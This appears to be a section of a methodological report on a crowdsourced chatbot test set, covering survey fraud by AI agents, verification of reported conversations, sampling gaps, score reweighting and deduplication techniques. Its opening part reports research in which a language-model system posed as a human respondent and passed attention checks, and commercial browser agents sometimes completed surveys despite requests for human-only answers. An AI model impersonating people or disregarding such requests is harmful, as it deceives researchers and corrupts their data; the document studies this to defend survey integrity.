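Bots have filled in surveys for decades, usually badly, but *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) showed that a language model could do it well. Westwood built a system that answered consistently in the character of an invented person and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. A single attention check, as in URS, would offer almost no protection against such a system. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent response comes from a human, but acknowledged that nobody had a precise measure of how common the problem was.

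The critics mostly accept the demonstration but dispute how far it applies to real surveys. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that completing one survey is much easier than remaining on a platform that checks identities and compares a member's behaviour across studies. They also object that Westwood did not release the code, so others can't test the result. *PNAS*, which had published Westwood's paper, rejected their reply. They disclose that one of them works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

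Since then, two large studies have tried to count automated respondents. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. It put the share of automated respondents at 11–16% on Mechanical Turk and at 1% or less on every other platform. Those it detected looked more like older bots than language models. It also found that differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more than automation or AI assistance. Quality was highest on platforms with their own panels and lowest on marketplaces that resell access to other companies' panels.

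Prolific paid for that study and supplied the detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* The detector had made no mistakes on 125 surveys completed by AI and 124 completed by people. Westwood, who had declined to take part, pointed out that outside researchers could not verify the findings because they had no access to the detector. More importantly for URS, the study recruited people with high approval ratings, while Wang and colleagues applied no filter, so the 1% figure may not hold for samples like theirs.

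The other count comes from university researchers who published their data. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, first gave 12 detection tests to 211 people in person and kept the five that people rarely failed but AI systems often did. Of the people tested in person, 2.4% failed at least one of the five, compared with 6.0% of respondents on Prolific and 41.0% on Mechanical Turk. Rates on the other five platforms were between 8.6% and 19.6%. The difference between Prolific and the in-person group was small enough to be chance. Some of those who failed online may have been real people who looked up answers or pasted text.

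Zhang and colleagues also commissioned a system whose designer knew all the tests in advance. It passed every test they ran on it, but each survey cost $6.23 to complete and paid only $1. They conclude that fraud of this quality is unprofitable. That was true at the prices they found, and £1.50 for a URS questionnaire would not have covered the cost either, but running AI systems may get cheaper. They add that their tests may miss people who use a language model to help with their own answers.

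Commercial AI agents that operate a web browser for a user sometimes refuse to take surveys. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin ran three of them on their questionnaire, 90 times each. Google's Gemini never completed it. Anthropic's Claude completed it 35 times, but never when the researchers had asked for human answers only. Perplexity's agent completed it 28 times, including seven times despite that request. Newer versions may behave differently, but this result is another reason to ask for human answers only.

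Automated respondents are unlikely to have supplied many of the cases in URS, since Wang and colleagues collected them in February 2024 and Xu and Malkin saw no sign of browser agents among their participants as late as August 2025. In a new study, an agent with access to its owner's chatbot account could look up real conversations and report those. The cases would be genuine, but the agent would have to guess how satisfied its owner had been.

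### What the platforms have done

Amazon permanently closed Mechanical Turk, the platform with the worst results, on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026). TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) reports that the company gave no specific reason. The figures of 83.7% and 41.0% therefore describe a platform that nobody can use any more, though some of its workers may have moved to others.

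Prolific has added live identity checks for members and software that looks for automated or AI-assisted answers during a study, according to *How Prolific detects bots and AI in online research* (Denison, 2025). *Authenticity checks* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the bot detector was 100% accurate in the company's internal tests. Prolific promises researchers double their money back for participants it flags. Westwood wants verification to go further, and argues in Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) that the technology to confirm human participation already exists and only the will to use it is lacking.

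Better identity checks would help establish that 712 participants are 712 people, but a verified person could still make up a conversation. Using a detector of AI-assisted answers on the boxes where participants paste their conversations could even do harm, because it might flag people who did what the researchers asked.

### Checking that a conversation took place

The most useful evidence about a case is its date. If researchers accept only conversations that began before they announced the survey, a chat invented in response to it doesn't qualify, however convincing it looks. This rule also excludes a few genuine conversations from the days after the announcement, which is an acceptable loss. A participant could add a new question to an old conversation, but under the URS rule only the first valid question becomes a test item, and that would normally be an old one. Researchers still need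 a date that the participant can't simply type in, which is difficult to get.

A share link opens a copy of the conversation on the chatbot company's own website, so it shows that the chatbot produced the answer. A participant who types both sides into a form could have written them without using a chatbot. Wang and colleagues accepted both links and typed conversations and don't report how many of each they received. Requiring links would exclude services that don't offer them and users who don't want to create a public page. And unless the page shows when the conversation began, a chat from a minute ago looks the same as one from last year.

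An export of the whole account is stronger evidence, provided that it includes dates. Researchers can also see from it whether the reported cases are among hundreds of others or are the only ones in a newly created account. But few people would share their entire chatbot history for £1.50, and a study that required it would become data donation, with much greater privacy risks. Researchers could reduce these risks by having a program on the participant's own computer check whether the reported conversations appear in the export with early enough dates, and send back only a yes or no.

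Asking follow-up questions takes fewer resources and can help detect invented cases. Someone who needed to know how long croissants keep can probably say why they had so many. Someone who invented the case has to make up a reason, though a chatbot can supply a plausible one in seconds, and Westwood's system kept an invented persona consistent across a whole survey. Follow-up questions work better in conversation. Rilla and colleagues consider live supervised sessions the most secure form of verification, but note that they take staff time. The study of 16 computer science students described in section 2 used this approach.

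Researchers could invite 50 randomly chosen participants, rather than everyone, to individual ten-minute video calls and ask them to find their reported conversations in their chat history. This would take a little over eight hours in total. If all 50 could do it, the researchers could be about 95% confident that fewer than 6% of participants had invented cases (if the true rate were 6%, the chance of finding none among 50 would be 0.94 to the power of 50, or about 4.5%). They would need to treat refusals carefully, because people who had invented cases would be the most likely to decline. Even so, the calls would provide some of the ground truth that Xu and Malkin lacked.

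Researchers could also create invented cases deliberately, by asking some volunteers to report real conversations and others to make them up, and then test whether reviewers can tell them apart. Xu and Malkin tried something similar in a pilot study, assigning 88 students to use or not use a language model. They found that students in a supervised room behaved differently from people online, so an experiment on invented cases would probably need participants from the same platform as the main study.

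Pay affects how many people want to cheat. Paying for each case would reward invention. A flat payment avoids that, but combined with a minimum of five cases, it pressures anyone who has only three to invent two more. It would be better to pay everyone for their time and say clearly that one case is enough. But people with long histories may then also stop at one, so researchers would need more participants to collect the same number of cases. At £1.50 per person, 1,846 people reporting one case each would cost about £2,770 before platform fees, compared with at most £1,068 for the 712 participants in URS.

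There is still little evidence on how much pay matters. In *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) have registered an experiment on the economic reasons for using AI in surveys, with about 3,000 Prolific participants. The experiment runs until 31 December 2026 and concerns AI-written answers, so invented conversations would still need an equivalent experiment.

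## Whether reported cases represent actual use

Even if every reported case is genuine, the cases together may misrepresent how people use chatbots, for three reasons. The people who answer the questionnaire may differ from chatbot users as a whole. The few conversations that participants submit may not be typical of all the ones they have had. Participants may also misremember what happened in a conversation.

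Suppose an accountant asks a chatbot every day to reword letters to clients. Her letters will be missing from the test if she has never joined a crowdsourcing platform (the recruitment gap), or if she takes part but submits a recipe because the letters are confidential (the selection gap). If she submits a letter but types the request from memory, turning three hasty messages into one careful question, the test won't contain her original wording (the recall gap).

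Pasting or linking to a conversation removes most of the recall gap, because the transcript preserves what both sides wrote. Participants still rely on memory for what they wanted and how satisfied they were, and they may leave out conversations they have forgotten. Neither pasting nor a larger sample reduces the recruitment gap or the selection gap. If people join and choose what to report in the same way, a larger sample only gives a more precise measurement of the same skewed mix.

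Wang and colleagues acknowledge the recruitment gap, writing that their main platform doesn't provide a random selection of chatbot users, so their participants may differ from typical ones. They argue that URS is still closer to real usage than test sets designed by people, written by models, or drawn from a single source. The first two comparisons seem right, but the third is less clear because a random sample of one company's logs has no selection gap. Wang and colleagues also suggest that the mix of chatbot services in URS may reflect natural usage because the researchers didn't control which services people reported, but participants determined that mix when they chose their cases.

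### Self-reports compared with records

The recall gap can be large when people describe their chatbot use from memory. Voncken (2025), in *Reported vs. Logged ChatGPT Use*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, surveyed 93 people and invited them to donate their exported ChatGPT histories. To protect privacy, Voncken did not link anyone's answers to their file, so the thesis compares the survey answers of 24 donors, as a group, with a set of 24 donated logs.

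The groups agreed fairly well on how much people used ChatGPT. Sessions per day and minutes per session overlapped, and the survey donors reported only about 2.5 more sessions a week than the logs contained. The groups differed much more on what people typed. Paragraph-length prompts were 54 percentage points more common in the survey answers, and one-line prompts were 42 points more common in the logs. With 24 people in each group, chance could produce a difference of up to about 28 points, so both differences are probably real, but their size is uncertain.

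One explanation is that people asked about a typical prompt think of the message that opened a task and forget follow-ups such as "shorter please". If so, the error matters less for URS, which keeps only the first valid question and takes its wording from the submission.

The other large difference in Voncken's data is more of a problem for URS. The logs covered a median of four broad kinds of task, while the survey answers covered only two. Coding and translation were especially likely to be missing from the answers. Part of the difference may arise because a long history can include something the person tried once and wouldn't think to mention. But participants who can think of only two of the four things they use a chatbot for will probably choose their cases from those two. Poor recall can therefore widen the selection gap even when every submitted transcript is accurate.

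Dolan (2025), in *Most people rarely use AI*, describes a study by McKinley, Markowitz and colleagues, *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Use and Its Psychological Correlates via Months of Web-Browsing Data*. The study covered 499 students and 455 members of the general public, who shared up to 90 days of Chrome history. AI sites accounted for an average of 1% of the students' visits and 0.44% of the public's. The public sample also estimated how often they used AI, but their estimates correlated only moderately with their browsing. Some of the disagreement may be because the records left out phone apps. A person who used ChatGPT only on a phone could correctly report heavy use and still look like a non-user. The histories also contained no conversations, so they can't show whether people misjudge what they use AI for.

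*How Well Do People Report Time Spent on Facebook?* (Ernala, Burke and colleagues, 2020) matched survey answers from 49,934 users in 15 countries with Facebook's server logs. Each person answered one of ten questions about their use. Answers to the best question, which offered five ranges for the number of daily visits, had a correlation of 0.42 with the logs. Of the people asked to type in a number of hours, 89% overestimated, while 64% of those asked to type in a number of visits underestimated. Researchers therefore can't correct self-reports by assuming that people always exaggerate or always understate.

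Ernala and colleagues also measured how survey respondents differed from users in general, which is rarely possible. Facebook had shown the invitation to random samples of users, but those who responded had spent 115% more time on the site in the past month than a random sample had. Random invitations can therefore still produce an unrepresentative group of respondents.

People may also deliberately leave out some uses. *Co-Writing with AI* (2026), a study of how students use AI in academic writing, warns that its own survey data may understate use because people conceal it to seem competent or avoid disapproval. URS participants have another reason to be cautious, since strangers may read their submissions. A student who has a chatbot write half their essays can easily submit a question about the Marvel films instead.

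### Whole histories from donors

The main alternative is data donation, which removes most of the selection gap because researchers choose from the donor's whole history. A donor could still delete a conversation before exporting the rest.

*Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) presents InVivoGPT, a dataset of about 138,000 ChatGPT conversations donated by 300 people in the United States, Germany, Italy, Spain and France, an average of 461 per person. The researchers recruited the donors on Prolific and had them request their ChatGPT data under EU data protection law. They paid donors $5 for their conversations, $2 for a survey, and up to $5 more for optional files.

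Donors needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity to qualify. This threshold suits a study of how use changes over time, but it excludes occasional users. Karnam and colleagues applied it to the 2.6 million users in the WildChat logs, and only 837 met it. The donors were also 61% male, and only four were 65 or older.

Heavy users may want different things from beginners. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The count of tasks tried is cumulative, so it could not fall, but the rise in daily messages suggests that people who have used ChatGPT for longer rely on it more.

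In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) set no such minimum. They recruited 1,252 active ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through the crowdsourcing platform Clickworker. These users donated 202,590 conversations, after a program on each donor's device had removed names and contact details. The median donor had 60 conversations, and a quarter had 15 or fewer. Two-thirds of the donors were men, and many were students. All of them did paid online tasks, which affected the topics as well as the demographics. Earning money online was among the largest topics in India and Pakistan, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella expect that office workers would have shown more work use, and of a different kind.

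Asking people to donate their chat histories can widen the gap between the people recruited and users as a whole, because fewer people will share a whole history than a few chosen conversations. Only 24 of Voncken's 93 respondents donated. Those who refuse may be the people with the most private conversations, in which case donated histories would still contain too few such conversations.

Even so, the donated histories contain much that people might not submit to a public dataset. Health was the most common topic in InVivoGPT (10.1% of conversations), followed by finance (9.4%). In the four-country study, health made up 10.1% of conversations in India and 17.3% in Brazil. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella also found that conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or reflections had grown from a few percent to about a fifth of all conversations. They read 100 of these from each country,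 and nearly all included a request. One user listed symptoms and then asked what a newly prescribed medicine does. This would make a good test question, because a model that ignored the symptoms would answer it badly, but few people seem likely to submit it through a form that warns of publication.

Much of this growth came after URS, so the donated histories don't show how many such conversations URS participants had held back by February 2024. *How students (really) use ChatGPT* (Ammari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is closer in time, with 10,536 messages dating from December 2022 to January 2024, but these came from only 36 undergraduates, too few to estimate the mix of uses among people in general.

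### Shares of users and shares of conversations

In the survey that accompanied InVivoGPT, 45% of donors named medical advice as one of their main uses of ChatGPT, but only 10.1% of the conversations were about health. The donors may still have reported their use accurately, because the first figure is a share of users and the second is a share of conversations. Suppose 100 people have 100 conversations each. If 45 of them talk about health in 22 conversations each and the others never do, then 45% of users talk about health, but only about 10% of all conversations are about it.

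A use can also make up a larger share of conversations than of users. If one person in 100 has 1,000 role-playing conversations and the other 99 have ten conversations each about other things, role-play involves 1% of users but about half of all conversations. Counting conversations gives heavy users more weight. In the four-country study, a donor at the upper quartile had 193 conversations and one at the lower quartile had 15, so the first counts about 13 times as much.

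The intent shares in URS are neither of these. The limit of ten cases per person reduces the influence of heavy users, and the request for "distinct" cases, discussed in section 2, can reduce a common use's share of the reported cases. Someone with 91 translation conversations and nine others, each for a different purpose, could report each of the ten uses once. Translation would then be 91% of their conversations and 10% of their reported cases.

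A share of messages also differs from a share of conversations, because a user who has an email revised six times in one conversation contributes one conversation but at least six messages. OpenAI's *Data dictionary* defines the company's published topic shares as shares of each month's messages, while URS takes one question from each conversation.

### URS beside measured ChatGPT use

Text assistance accounts for 6.7% of URS cases. The most useful measurements of actual use come from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used software to classify a representative sample of conversations from ChatGPT's consumer service. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together accounted for nearly 80%. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* puts practical guidance at about 29% and reports that seeking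 information had risen from 14% to 24%, while writing had fallen from 36% to 24%.

Writing was therefore at least three and a half times as common in ChatGPT as text assistance is in URS. The different units don't seem to explain much of this gap. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella applied the same topic list to whole conversations and still found that writing made up 21.5% of them, though for a different group of users. Comparing data from the same period would probably widen the gap, because writing was a larger part of ChatGPT use in its early years, when URS participants had their conversations.

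The categories don't match well either. A request for a short story counts as writing in the ChatGPT categories, but a URS participant could reasonably have called it creativity or leisure. Even if every Seek Creativity case in URS counted as writing, writing's share of URS cases would rise only to 17%. Practical guidance has no single equivalent in URS. It includes tutoring, which would fall under problem-solving in URS, and personal advice and ideas, which have their own intents. Seeking information and Factual QA are the closest pair, at 24% of ChatGPT use and 31% of URS cases.

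The most likely causes of the shortage of text assistance are the two described in section 2: the request for distinct cases and people's reluctance to publish their own text. Editing is especially common among ChatGPT writing requests, so this reluctance could have a large effect. Nobody has tested these explanations, but a researcher could ask people who donate their whole chat histories to pick five conversations for publication, then compare those with the rest.

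The same three topics are still the most common in newer figures. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) also reports that multimedia, such as making and analysing images, had reached 7.8% of messages and was the fastest-growing use. URS has no intent for multimedia, so its scores don't measure how well a model handles this part of current use.

The company's figures also omit some usage. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which covers messages up to September 2026, excludes business accounts and the coding tool Codex, so OpenAI expects it to understate business and technical use. It also excludes users who gave an age under 18 and people who opted out of having their conversations used for training. People who often paste in confidential documents seem more likely than most to opt out. If so, the measured share of writing may also be too low.

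### Reweighting the URS scores

The mix of intents matters only if models are better at some intents than at others, and the URS scores show that they are. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus came second overall with 7.50, just ahead of Alibaba's Qwen-max with 7.48. But Qwen-max scored higher than Claude 3 Opus on text assistance, 8.24 to 7.66.

A model's overall score is the average of its scores on each intent, weighted by that intent's share of the test. Text assistance makes up about 8% of the scored cases. To see how the score would change if text assistance had the same share as writing has in ChatGPT, one can raise its weight to 24% and scale the other intents down to a total of 76%. Each text assistance case then counts about three times as much as before (24 ÷ 8), and every other case about 0.83 times as much (76 ÷ 92).

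Without the text cases, Claude 3 Opus averages 7.486 and Qwen-max 7.412. Their new overall scores are:

- Claude 3 Opus: 0.76 × 7.486 + 0.24 × 7.66 = 7.53
- Qwen-max: 0.76 × 7.412 + 0.24 × 8.24 = 7.61

The order has reversed, though both models' answers are the same. The two models tie when text assistance makes up about 11% of the test, so even a small correction to its share would be enough to reverse them. Changing first place would take a much larger correction. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 8.15 overall, and Qwen-max would overtake it only if text assistance made up about two-thirds of the test.

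Language has an even larger effect. English makes up 55% of the full dataset but only about 19% of the scored cases (about 200), judging by the published scores for each language. On factual questions, for example, Qwen-max averaged 8.30 in English, 7.44 in Chinese and 7.64 overall, which is possible only if about 23% of those questions were in English. The 19% comes from repeating this calculation for every intent. Qwen-max outscored Claude 3 Opus on all six intents in English, but Claude 3 Opus led on four of the six in Chinese.

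| Mix of cases | Claude 3 Opus | Qwen-max |
|---|---|---|
| Scored cases as published, 8% text assistance | 7.50 | 7.48 |
| Text assistance raised to 24% | 7.53 | 7.61 |
| Text assistance raised to 36%, the earlier ChatGPT share | 7.55 | 7.71 |
| Intents in the proportions of all 1,846 cases | 7.47 | 7.45 |
| Intents and languages in the proportions of all 1,846 cases | 7.55 | 7.72 |

Claude 3 Opus still leads when the scored cases are weighted to match the intents of the full dataset, but Qwen-max leads by about 0.17 when the weights also match the languages. This correction uses only the published URS counts and scores, not outside data on ChatGPT. 55% is not necessarily the right share for English, since a company in Shanghai should use a different share from one in Leeds.

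A lead of 0.02 was not good evidence that one model was better. Suppose the difference between the two models' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points across questions, which is only a guess. The overall difference would then have a standard error of about 0.06. Raising the weight of text assistance to 24% would increase the standard error to about 0.07, because 82 cases would determine nearly a quarter of the score. The new lead of 0.08 would be only slightly larger than that. It is safest to conclude that the two models were about equal overall on this test and that Qwen-max was probably better at text assistance.

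### What weighting can't repair

Weighting corrects how much each intent counts, but not which cases represent it. If people held back their contracts and client letters, the text cases in URS will lean towards cases such as New Year messages and news articles. Giving those cases more weight doesn't test whether a model can edit a contract. The weighted result is right only if models would score about the same on the missing cases as on the reported ones, and the selection gap gives some reason to doubt that.

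Weighting also can't help where there are no cases, as with multimedia, and it is risky where there are few. Only about eight of the scored leisure cases were in English. If one of them were badly judged, a large weight would magnify the error's effect on the overall score. Demographic weights would carry the same risk, since InVivoGPT's four donors aged 65 or over would have to represent all older ChatGPT users.

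The target shares must also suit the evaluation's purpose. ChatGPT's shares describe its own users, and OpenAI doesn't offer the service in mainland China, so they are a poor guide to what many Chinese speakers want from a chatbot. They also go out of date. Writing's share, for example, fell from 36% to 24%. A use can matter more than its share, so a question about a medicine may deserve extra weight because a wrong answer could do more harm than a dull slogan.

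For someone choosing a model, the scores for each intent are therefore more useful than any overall average. A translator who uses a chatbot almost entirely for text could ignore the overall ranking and start with Qwen-max, which beat even GPT-4o on text assistance, 8.24 to 7.86. An office could weight the scores by how often each kind of request appears in a month of its own logs. That would avoid the recruitment gap, since the weights would come from its own staff, but the test cases would still be those that URS participants were willing to submit.

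## What counts as a duplicate

Wang and colleagues removed repeats only within each participant's submissions, so the same question from two people could enter URS twice, and a model that answers it well would earn the points twice. An evaluator needs a rule for when two questions are the same before deciding whether this double counting is a problem.

### Four levels of sameness

Take five invented questions:

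- A: "How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge?"
- B: "how long does cooked rice keep in the fridge"
- C: "How long does cooked rice keep in a fridge?"
- D: "When should I throw out leftover rice I've refrigerated?"
- E: "How long does cooked chicken keep in the fridge?"

| Level | Rule | Pairs it merges | Questions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Same words in the same order, ignoring capitals and punctuation | A–B | 4 |
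| Near-identical text | At most one word differs | A–B, A–C, B–C, A–E, B–E | 2 or 3 |
| Same meaning | One answer would serve both | Every pair among A, B, C and D | 2 |
| Same need, different details | Both users want the same kind of help | All ten pairs | 1 |

Requests that count as duplicates at one level may not count as duplicates at a looser one. C and E each differ from A by one word, but only E's word can change the answer. A rule that compares text therefore merges A with E, even though they are separate under a rule that compares meaning. The loosest level can also remove far too much. If every request to improve an email expresses the same need, only one email would be left to represent them all.

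### Matching by words

To find identical text, a program first normalises each question, usually by putting it in lower case, reducing repeated spaces to one and stripping punctuation from the ends. A hash function then turns the result into a fixed-length number. Identical texts always get the same number and different texts almost never share one, so the program only has to look for repeated numbers. This merges A and B. Normalisation can also remove characters that affect the meaning. A rule that treats # as punctuation turns "How do I learn C#" into a question about C, a different programming language.

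For near-identical text, the usual measure is the Jaccard overlap, which Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents*, calls resemblance. The program cuts each question into overlapping sequences of w words, which *Syntactic Clustering of the Web* calls shingles, and divides the number of sequences the questions share by the number that occur in either:

J(x, y) = |S(x) ∩ S(y)| / |S(x) ∪ S(y)|

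With w = 2, A has eight sequences: "how long", "long does", "does cooked", "cooked rice", "rice keep", "keep in", "in the" and "the fridge". C also has eight, and differs only in the last two ("in a", "a fridge"). A and C share six of their ten distinct sequences, so J = 6/10 = 0.6. E has "cooked chicken" and "chicken keep" in place of "cooked rice" and "rice keep", so it also shares six of ten with A. Because both pairs score 0.6, no threshold on this measure can merge A with C and keep A separate from E.

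The threshold and the order of the questions both affect which ones are kept. A threshold of 0.7 keeps A, C and E. At 0.5, A matches both C and E, but C and E share only four of twelve sequences (0.33), so they don't match each other. A greedy pass goes through the list in order and drops any question that matches one it has already kept. It keeps only A if A comes first, but keeps both C and E if either of them comes first.

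Some methods avoid this dependence on order, but they give different results. One links every matching pair and keeps one question from each connected group. That leaves a single question here, because A connects C to E. *Consistent and Distinctive* (2026) instead treats the task as finding the largest set in which no two questions are linked, which would keep C and E.

The 1,846 cases in URS form about 1.7 million pairs, few enough for a computer to calculate every overlap exactly. For much larger collections, MinHash estimates the overlap from a small sample. It assigns each word sequence a random number and records the lowest number among each question's sequences. Every sequence found in either question is equally likely to have the lowest number, and the two recorded numbers match exactly when the sequence with the lowest number is in both questions. The chance of a match is therefore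 the overlap, J. If this is repeated with 100 independent sets of random numbers, the share of matches estimates J, with a standard error of about 0.05 when J is 0.6.

SimHash reduces each text to one string of bits. It hashes every small piece of the text, such as each pair of neighbouring characters, then adds up the hashes at each position, counting a 1 as +1 and a 0 as −1. The final bit is 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, three pieces with the hashes 1010, 1001 and 0011 give 1011. The distance between two texts is the number of positions where their strings differ.

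A limit of three differing bits out of 64 can work well for whole web pages, where a changed word barely affects the vote. In a short question, a changed word affects the vote a lot. If the vote uses pairs of characters, A and C should differ by about seven bits on average, and A and E by about nine, so a limit of three would probably miss both matches.

### Matching by meaning

D shares no two-word sequence with A, so finding that pair requires some representation of meaning. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, and the program compares two lists u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

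cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

A value near 1 means that the model places the texts close together. Researchers choose a threshold and then usually make a greedy pass.

But two questions can be close together and still have different answers. Much of the evidence comes from semantic caches, which store a chatbot's earlier answers and reuse one when a new question looks similar enough, so a wrong match gives the user the wrong answer. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that a similarity threshold can work only if the right matches score higher than the wrong ones. If a model places A closer to E than to D, which seems likely given the wording, every threshold low enough to merge A with D also merges A with E.

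*InstCache* (2024) tested a cache on English questions from WildChat and had a language model judge whether the matched questions would have similar answers. At a similarity threshold of 0.9, 29.86% of the matches were wrong, including one that paired a question about Alan Turing's views on consciousness with one about Hugh Everett's. Raising the threshold to 0.95 increased the share of wrong matches to 33.55%. The cache matched 22.00% of all questions at the lower threshold and 17.68% at the higher one, so the higher threshold removed correct matches for about 3.7% of questions and wrong matches for only about 0.6%. The embedding model was small and old, so a newer one may do better.

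More recent work still finds errors in both directions. *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) tested 200 queries about company data. The similarity filter accepted all 146 that needed a new answer as matches for earlier queries, and rejected seven of the 54 that could have reused an old answer. Further checks, such as whether the region and time period matched, then rejected all 146.

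Even with a single embedding model, one similarity threshold may not suit every question. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) cites earlier evidence that the similarity scores of right and wrong matches overlap heavily, and that the best threshold varies widely from one stored question to another. It also notes that having a language model check each match slows down a live service. Someone building an evaluation set has to check the matches only once, so it makes sense to set a low threshold and have a person or a language model decide which matches are duplicates.

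Comparing answers as well as questions may help identify duplicates. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) joins each question to its correct answer before embedding them, then removes duplicates in a greedy pass with a similarity threshold of 0.90. For reported cases, researchers could use the chatbot's original answer, though two chatbots may answer the same question quite differently.

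### How three recent benchmarks removed duplicates

In *Cookie-Bench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) test how well models build web pages and apps. About half of their requests came from real users, and crowdworkers wrote the rest. Starting from 1,000 candidates, they merged identical text and then linked requests whose SimHash strings were within a distance of 3, which left 965. Another pass with a cosine similarity threshold of 0.85 reduced this to 964.

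That last pass compared short character sequences instead of neural embeddings, giving more weight to sequences that are rare in the collection (a method known as TF-IDF). For Cookie-Bench, Yang and colleagues wanted a tool that ran offline and gave the same result every time. They write that it catches synonyms, but it can only do so when the surrounding text is similar. It would give A and D a low similarity score. Its removal of only one request is therefore weak evidence that the other 964 all differ in meaning.

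The finished Cookie-Bench again has 1,000 entries. According to the paper, this is due to manual adjustments during expert review, and the reviewers deliberately kept some duplicates as "taxonomy-anchor controls", apparently as fixed reference points for the categories. Restoring all 36 removed requests would give exactly 1,000, but later quality checks also rejected requests, so reviewers may have added new ones too. The paper doesn't give the number of duplicates that remain. Its language counts also conflict. In one passage, the target is 300 requests in Chinese, 300 in English and about 66 in each of six other languages. In another, the reported counts are 239, 239 and 53, which total only 796. Readers who need the number of different requests would have to count them in the released file.

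*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment. The researchers searched WildChat for opening messages that had drawn one of nine kinds of harmful reply, and found 1,047 candidates. They merged identical messages, combining their labels, then went through the rest in a fixed order, dropping any message whose cosine similarity to one already kept was 0.85 or higher. This left 368. A manual review removed 46 of these (one in eight) because they were not in English or were similar messages that the program had missed.

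A message that had drawn three kinds of harmful reply could appear three times among the candidates, so the fall from 1,047 to 368 doesn't mean that two-thirds of users were repeating each other. Huang and colleagues don't report how many candidates remained after merging exact duplicates. Their 0.85 threshold also isn't equivalent to the 0.85 in Cookie-Bench, because they applied it to neural sentence embeddings.

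*HippoCamp* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) relied more on human judgement. Its 581 questions concern the personal files of three people, each a composite of several real participants. Annotators merged questions that expressed the same information need and differed only superficially in wording, which would cover A to D. They also removed questions that needed the same files and reasoning, even if the wording differed. An automated similarity check followed before release, but the paper doesn't report its threshold or how many questions were removed at each stage.

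Counting questions as duplicates when they require the same reasoning works well for a test of what an AI agent can do, because a second question with the same solution adds little. It works less well for a set of user-reported use cases, because a model may succeed at one request and fail at another that needs the same skill. For example, when two people ask for a shorter email, the model may cut the small talk from one and the deadline from the other.

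### Repeats from different people

Repeated prompts can make up a sizeable part of real chatbot traffic. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates cut the number of prompts by 20.14% on average and by 26.5% in the worst month. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

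Some of those repeats probably reflect common needs, but others are stock tests, such as asking how many r's there are in "strawberry". Repeats in URS would be ambiguous in the same way. Ten strangers independently asking how to word a resignation letter would show that many people want this, whereas ten students on one course pasting the same homework question would mostly show how the survey link spread. Invented cases may repeat too, since people in a hurry are likely to think of the same easy questions.

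Suppose that ten of 100 cases are the same question, submitted by ten different participants, and the other 90 are questions that only one participant each submitted. Model X scores 9 on the repeated question and averages 7.0 on the others. Model Y scores 6 on the repeated question and averages 7.2 on the others.

| Treatment of the repeated question | Its weight | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
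| Keep all ten copies | 10 | 7.20 | 7.08 |
| Keep at most five | 5 | 7.11 | 7.14 |
| Keep one, weighted by the square root of ten | 3.2 | 7.07 | 7.16 |
| Keep one | 1 | 7.02 | 7.19 |

Model X wins only if the repeated question has a weight above 6. Keeping all ten copies is right if the score should reflect the average reported case, and keeping one is right if it should reflect the variety of things people ask. Weighting the question by the square root of the number of copies is a compromise with no special justification.

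Repeats also make the score less certain, because more of it depends on one question. A standard formula for the effective number of items is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Keeping all ten copies gives 100² / (10² + 90), or about 53 effective items, while keeping one gives 91. Keeping one copy with a weight of 10 would take nine fewer requests to each model, but a single lucky answer would count ten times. It would be better to ask the question several times and average the scores.

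Model rankings on existing benchmarks can also depend on how questions are grouped and weighted. *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* (2024) grouped questions that the same models tended to get right or wrong, then scored models on one representative question from each group or with various question weights. Some models moved by as many as five places. Because the groups are based on model performance, they can contain questions that look nothing alike.

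For a user-reported set, the safest policy at this stage is to delete only exact repeats from the same person. Researchers can give each group of matching questions an identifier, record how many participants contributed to it, and publish scores both with all copies and with one per group. The tool behind Cookie-Bench saves a file showing which request replaced which, so anyone can inspect a merge and undo it. Participant counts wouldn't measure how often people ask a question (see section 4), but they would distinguish a question that ten people reported from one that a single person reported ten times.

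### Translations and templates

URS contains questions in English and Chinese, and a word-based method finds no overlap between a question and its translation. A multilingual embedding model can find such pairs, though less reliably than pairs within one language. *ChemCLIR-Bench* (2026) searched chemical patents with one such model. The right document in another language typically ranked about five times lower than the right one in the same language, and in 7% of searches it wasn't among the first 1,000 results.

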